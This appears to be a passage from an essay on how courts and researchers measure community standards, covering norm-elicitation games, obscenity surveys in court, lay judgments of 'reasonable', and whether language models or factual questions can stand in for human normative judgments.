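The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between an online gift card and a service that would help his wife look for work. About 32 percent of the men who had learned the figure chose the service, as did 23 percent of the others. Several months later, about 16 percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the rest.

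The question about women's work measures a judgment about what should be allowed, while signing up for the service is closer to a preference. Even among the informed men, most of those who thought women should be allowed to work did not choose the service. Some of their wives may already have had jobs or not wanted one, and some of the men may have accepted other women working but not their own wives.

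If such men had to estimate the community's standard as jurors, most would underestimate its tolerance. Discussion might not correct them, since each would hear the others describe a community stricter than the real one. A judge would get a more accurate picture by asking the jurors for their own opinions instead.

### Paying people to match each other

Economists have another way to measure what a group considers appropriate. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, told participants about a person who has $10 and may share it with a stranger. Participants rated each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate." They earned extra money if their rating of a randomly chosen division matched the most common rating in the room.

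In a second version, each person starts with $5, and one of them may give money to the other or take it. The possible outcomes are the same, but participants rated ending up with all the money as less appropriate when it meant taking the stranger's $5. Other people who played the two games were more generous in the version that allowed taking, as the ratings predicted. So the ratings captured something besides the possible outcomes that affects behavior.

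The payment gives participants a reason to think about the answer and removes the temptation to look virtuous. It also changes what they report, because a participant who wants the money should give the rating she expects the others to give, whatever she thinks herself. The others are guessing too, so she is predicting their guesses.

Suppose that 60 of 100 residents think late music is acceptable and 40 do not, but all 100 believe that most people object to it. Each of them earns the money by answering "inappropriate," and the researcher records complete agreement on a standard that most residents reject. If all 100 knew the true numbers, they would all answer "appropriate" and earn the same money, and the results would not show the 40 who object. Under majority rule that might not matter, but a court that used the unanimity rule, or required two-thirds, would need to know about them.

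The method is therefore suited to predicting how people will behave in front of one another. It is a poor way to collect the individual standards that an aggregation rule combines, unless the researcher also asks people for their own judgments. The Riyadh study avoided this problem by comparing the men's guesses with what the other men had said.

### Whether there is a consensus to find

Even jurors who know their neighbors' views will not have a standard to apply if those neighbors are badly divided. In *A Universal Standard for Obscenity?*, Fix (2016) argues that the *Miller* test relies on three unstated assumptions: that there is a single community to consult, that its members either agree or hold views from which jurors can work out one representative standard, and that jurors are willing to apply that standard when they disagree with it.

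Fix surveyed students at a large public university in the southeastern United States about different kinds of sexual images. He asked whether each kind was "inappropriate" rather than "obscene," because people commonly call anything pornographic obscene. He counted agreement by at least 75 percent as a consensus, and expected to find one only for the mildest images, such as a single nude adult. He concluded that the test faces strong practical difficulties.

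A student may find a picture "inappropriate" for a classroom wall, or simply in bad taste, and still think that any adult should be allowed to buy it. Whether a community has a standard also depends on how much agreement a standard requires. If 60 percent of a community condemns a film, it has no consensus by Fix's measure, but it has a clear standard under majority rule. Students are also younger than most jurors, although a more varied group would probably agree even less.

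Earlier surveys are hard to compare because their wording differs. Fix cites one that asked whether depictions of various acts in the mass media were offensive, another that asked whether the community tolerated the average adult's seeing adult films, and a third that asked whether particular images were "pornographic." These questions measure a reaction, a belief about what others tolerate, and a classification, respectively. None asks directly whether anyone should be allowed to show the material.

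### Surveys as evidence in court

In *The Empirical Double Standard*, the law professors Levine and Chao (2026) found fewer than thirty American obscenity cases since 1973 that discuss opinion surveys. A few courts welcomed the surveys. In *People v. Nelson* (1980), an Illinois appeals court considered a survey of 770 adults, most of whom found depictions of sex and nudity acceptable. The court said that a survey may be the only way to prove how acceptable a product is, as opposed to how available it is.

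More often, judges excluded the survey because it measured the wrong thing. In a Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Trainor* (1978), the defendant offered a telephone poll of 200 adults in the Boston area. The court objected that Boston might not represent the state, and that the questions were mainly about whether the community would let willing adults obtain explicit material, not whether it regarded the material as obscene. Those questions would have nearly fit the Canadian test, which was what people would tolerate others seeing.

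The objection was stronger in the Georgia prosecution of the publisher Larry Flynt, where 76 of 100 people surveyed said that standards for nudity and sex had become more accepting. All 76 could have been right about the trend and still found Flynt's eleven magazines intolerable.

Courts have sometimes misread the survey questions they approved. In *Saliba v. State* (1985), an Indiana court held that a relevant survey must ask about community acceptance, not personal acceptance. Yet the question it approved, which Linz and colleagues reproduce, began "Do you personally think it is acceptable" and asked for the respondent's own judgment of what the average adult may see. The court may have meant only that the question did not ask what respondents would enjoy watching. That is true, but a lawyer who followed the court's words literally would have written a different survey.

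Questions of this kind can be useful without settling a case. In *Research Design to Estimate Offensiveness of Pornographic Material in a Community*, the statistician Proctor (1990) reviewed surveys from an obscenity case in the Charlotte area. He found them informative about the community's views in general but doubted that they established what the case required.

Levine and Chao contrast these rulings with civil cases about trademarks, advertising, patents and competition, where judges often admit a survey with visible flaws and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. In obscenity cases, judges have excluded surveys altogether for similar flaws. Levine and Chao suggest that judges trust their own moral intuitions in criminal cases but have few intuitions about whether shoppers will confuse two brands.

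Another explanation may deserve more weight, which is that trademark surveys are easier to design. The legal question in a trademark case is whether consumers are likely to be confused, and researchers can test for confusion directly. In an obscenity case, nobody has decided whether to measure tolerance, acceptance or beliefs about the neighbors, so an opponent can always say that the survey measured the wrong thing. This explains why obscenity surveys attract objections, but not why judges so rarely let jurors hear both the survey and the objections, particularly when jurors would otherwise have to guess.

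Levine and Chao acknowledge a gap in their evidence. They studied published opinions, mostly from appeals of jury convictions. If a judge admitted a survey and the jury then acquitted, the case would probably not appear in their collection, so they may underestimate how often surveys succeed.

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities because doing so violates "standards of decency." A footnote cited more than twenty polls and surveys as supporting evidence, with majorities of 56 to 83 percent opposing such executions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that only legislation and jury verdicts were proper evidence of the community's values, and he also criticized the polls' wording and sampling. Respondents may also not have been judging decency, since a person can oppose a punishment because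 it is expensive or pointless without thinking it indecent.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

Surveys about reasonableness have to deal with a word that may itself mix the questions. If "reasonable" means "usual," an answer reports a belief about practice, and if it means "as things ought to be," it reports a judgment. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested this in three experiments by comparing people's estimates of the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount of something. The average answers for two of the topics were:

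| | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a customer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In both cases the reasonable amount lies between the average and the ideal, even though the ideal is lower than the average for trials and higher for refunds. Tobia found the same pattern for lawyers' fees, interest on loans, the time allowed for accepting a contract offer, and the number of loud events a year at a football field in a residential area. The average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable amount better than either did alone. He takes this as evidence for his hybrid theory, and compares reasonableness to normality, which also combines what is common with what is good.

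In the figures for trial delays, the reasonable amount is 70 percent of the way from the average to the ideal, while for refunds it is halfway, so a lawyer could not apply a single formula to both. But the pattern suggests that common practice affects jurors even when a judge tells them that custom is only evidence.

Averages like these can arise in two ways. Each person might combine the usual with the ideal and answer about ten weeks. Or 70 of 100 people might take "reasonable" to mean "ideal" and answer 7, while the other 30 take it to mean "average" and answer 17, which also gives a mean of (70 × 7 + 30 × 17) / 100 = 10 weeks. The difference matters for a jury because jurors in the first case share a concept and may disagree about how to apply it, while those in the second are answering different questions.

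The researchers also asked people what amount is reasonable, but a court needs to know the limit of what is reasonable. A person who considers ten weeks a reasonable delay may have no complaint about twelve. Markus Kneer (2022), in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, found that people's judgments of whether someone acted reasonably also depend on how things turned out. People may consider a driver reasonable if she took a small risk and hit nobody, but condemn her if she took the same risk and hit someone. A survey about conduct in general would not detect this effect, but jurors in a negligence case nearly always know that somebody got hurt.

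Tobia also argues that courts *should* apply a hybrid standard, partly because jurors already understand "reasonable" that way. This argument has some merit, since an instruction that conflicts with ordinary usage may fail. But it would not persuade Miller and Perry, who accept only normative definitions of reasonableness, because how people use a word does not show which conduct the law ought to permit.

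Some researchers have begun to ask whether language models could predict such answers. Yonathan Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) compared more than 10,000 simulated judgments with those of human participants in several legal settings. In negligence cases, some models, like the human participants, gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency. Simulated judgments could be a cheap way to check a judge's intuition. However, models trained on published experiments may partly be repeating their results, and a match with people in general does not show that a model can predict the standards of one county.

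### Asking for the facts or for the verdict

A researcher could try to avoid loaded words such as "reasonable" and "obscene" by asking people only for the relevant facts and then applying the rule herself. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same results as asking people whether someone has broken the rule. They were interested in machine-learning systems that learn to enforce rules from human answers, but their experiment studied the people who give those answers.

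Researchers invented a rule that banned aggressive-looking dogs from an apartment building. Some participants saw photographs and said whether each dog looked aggressive, without hearing about any rule. Others read the rule and said whether each dog violated it. The two groups' answers should logically have matched, because a dog violates the rule exactly when it looks aggressive. The researchers ran similar comparisons for a dress code, school meals and online comments.

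In all four cases, the descriptions from people asked only about the facts implied more violations than other people found when they judged directly. The difference ranged from about 8 percentage points for the dress code to about 20 for the dogs. Systems trained on the factual answers were also harsher than systems trained on the judgments. People seem to give the benefit of the doubt when they know their answer will count against someone, and people who are only describing facts have no reason to do so.

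The result creates a difficulty for surveys about obscenity. A researcher may ask whether a film appeals to a shameful interest in sex and whether it exceeds the usual limits of candor, then conclude from the answers that it is obscene. Respondents who knew that a bookseller's freedom depended on their answers might describe the same film more generously. To learn what residents would condemn, the researcher has to tell them that she is asking about condemnation.
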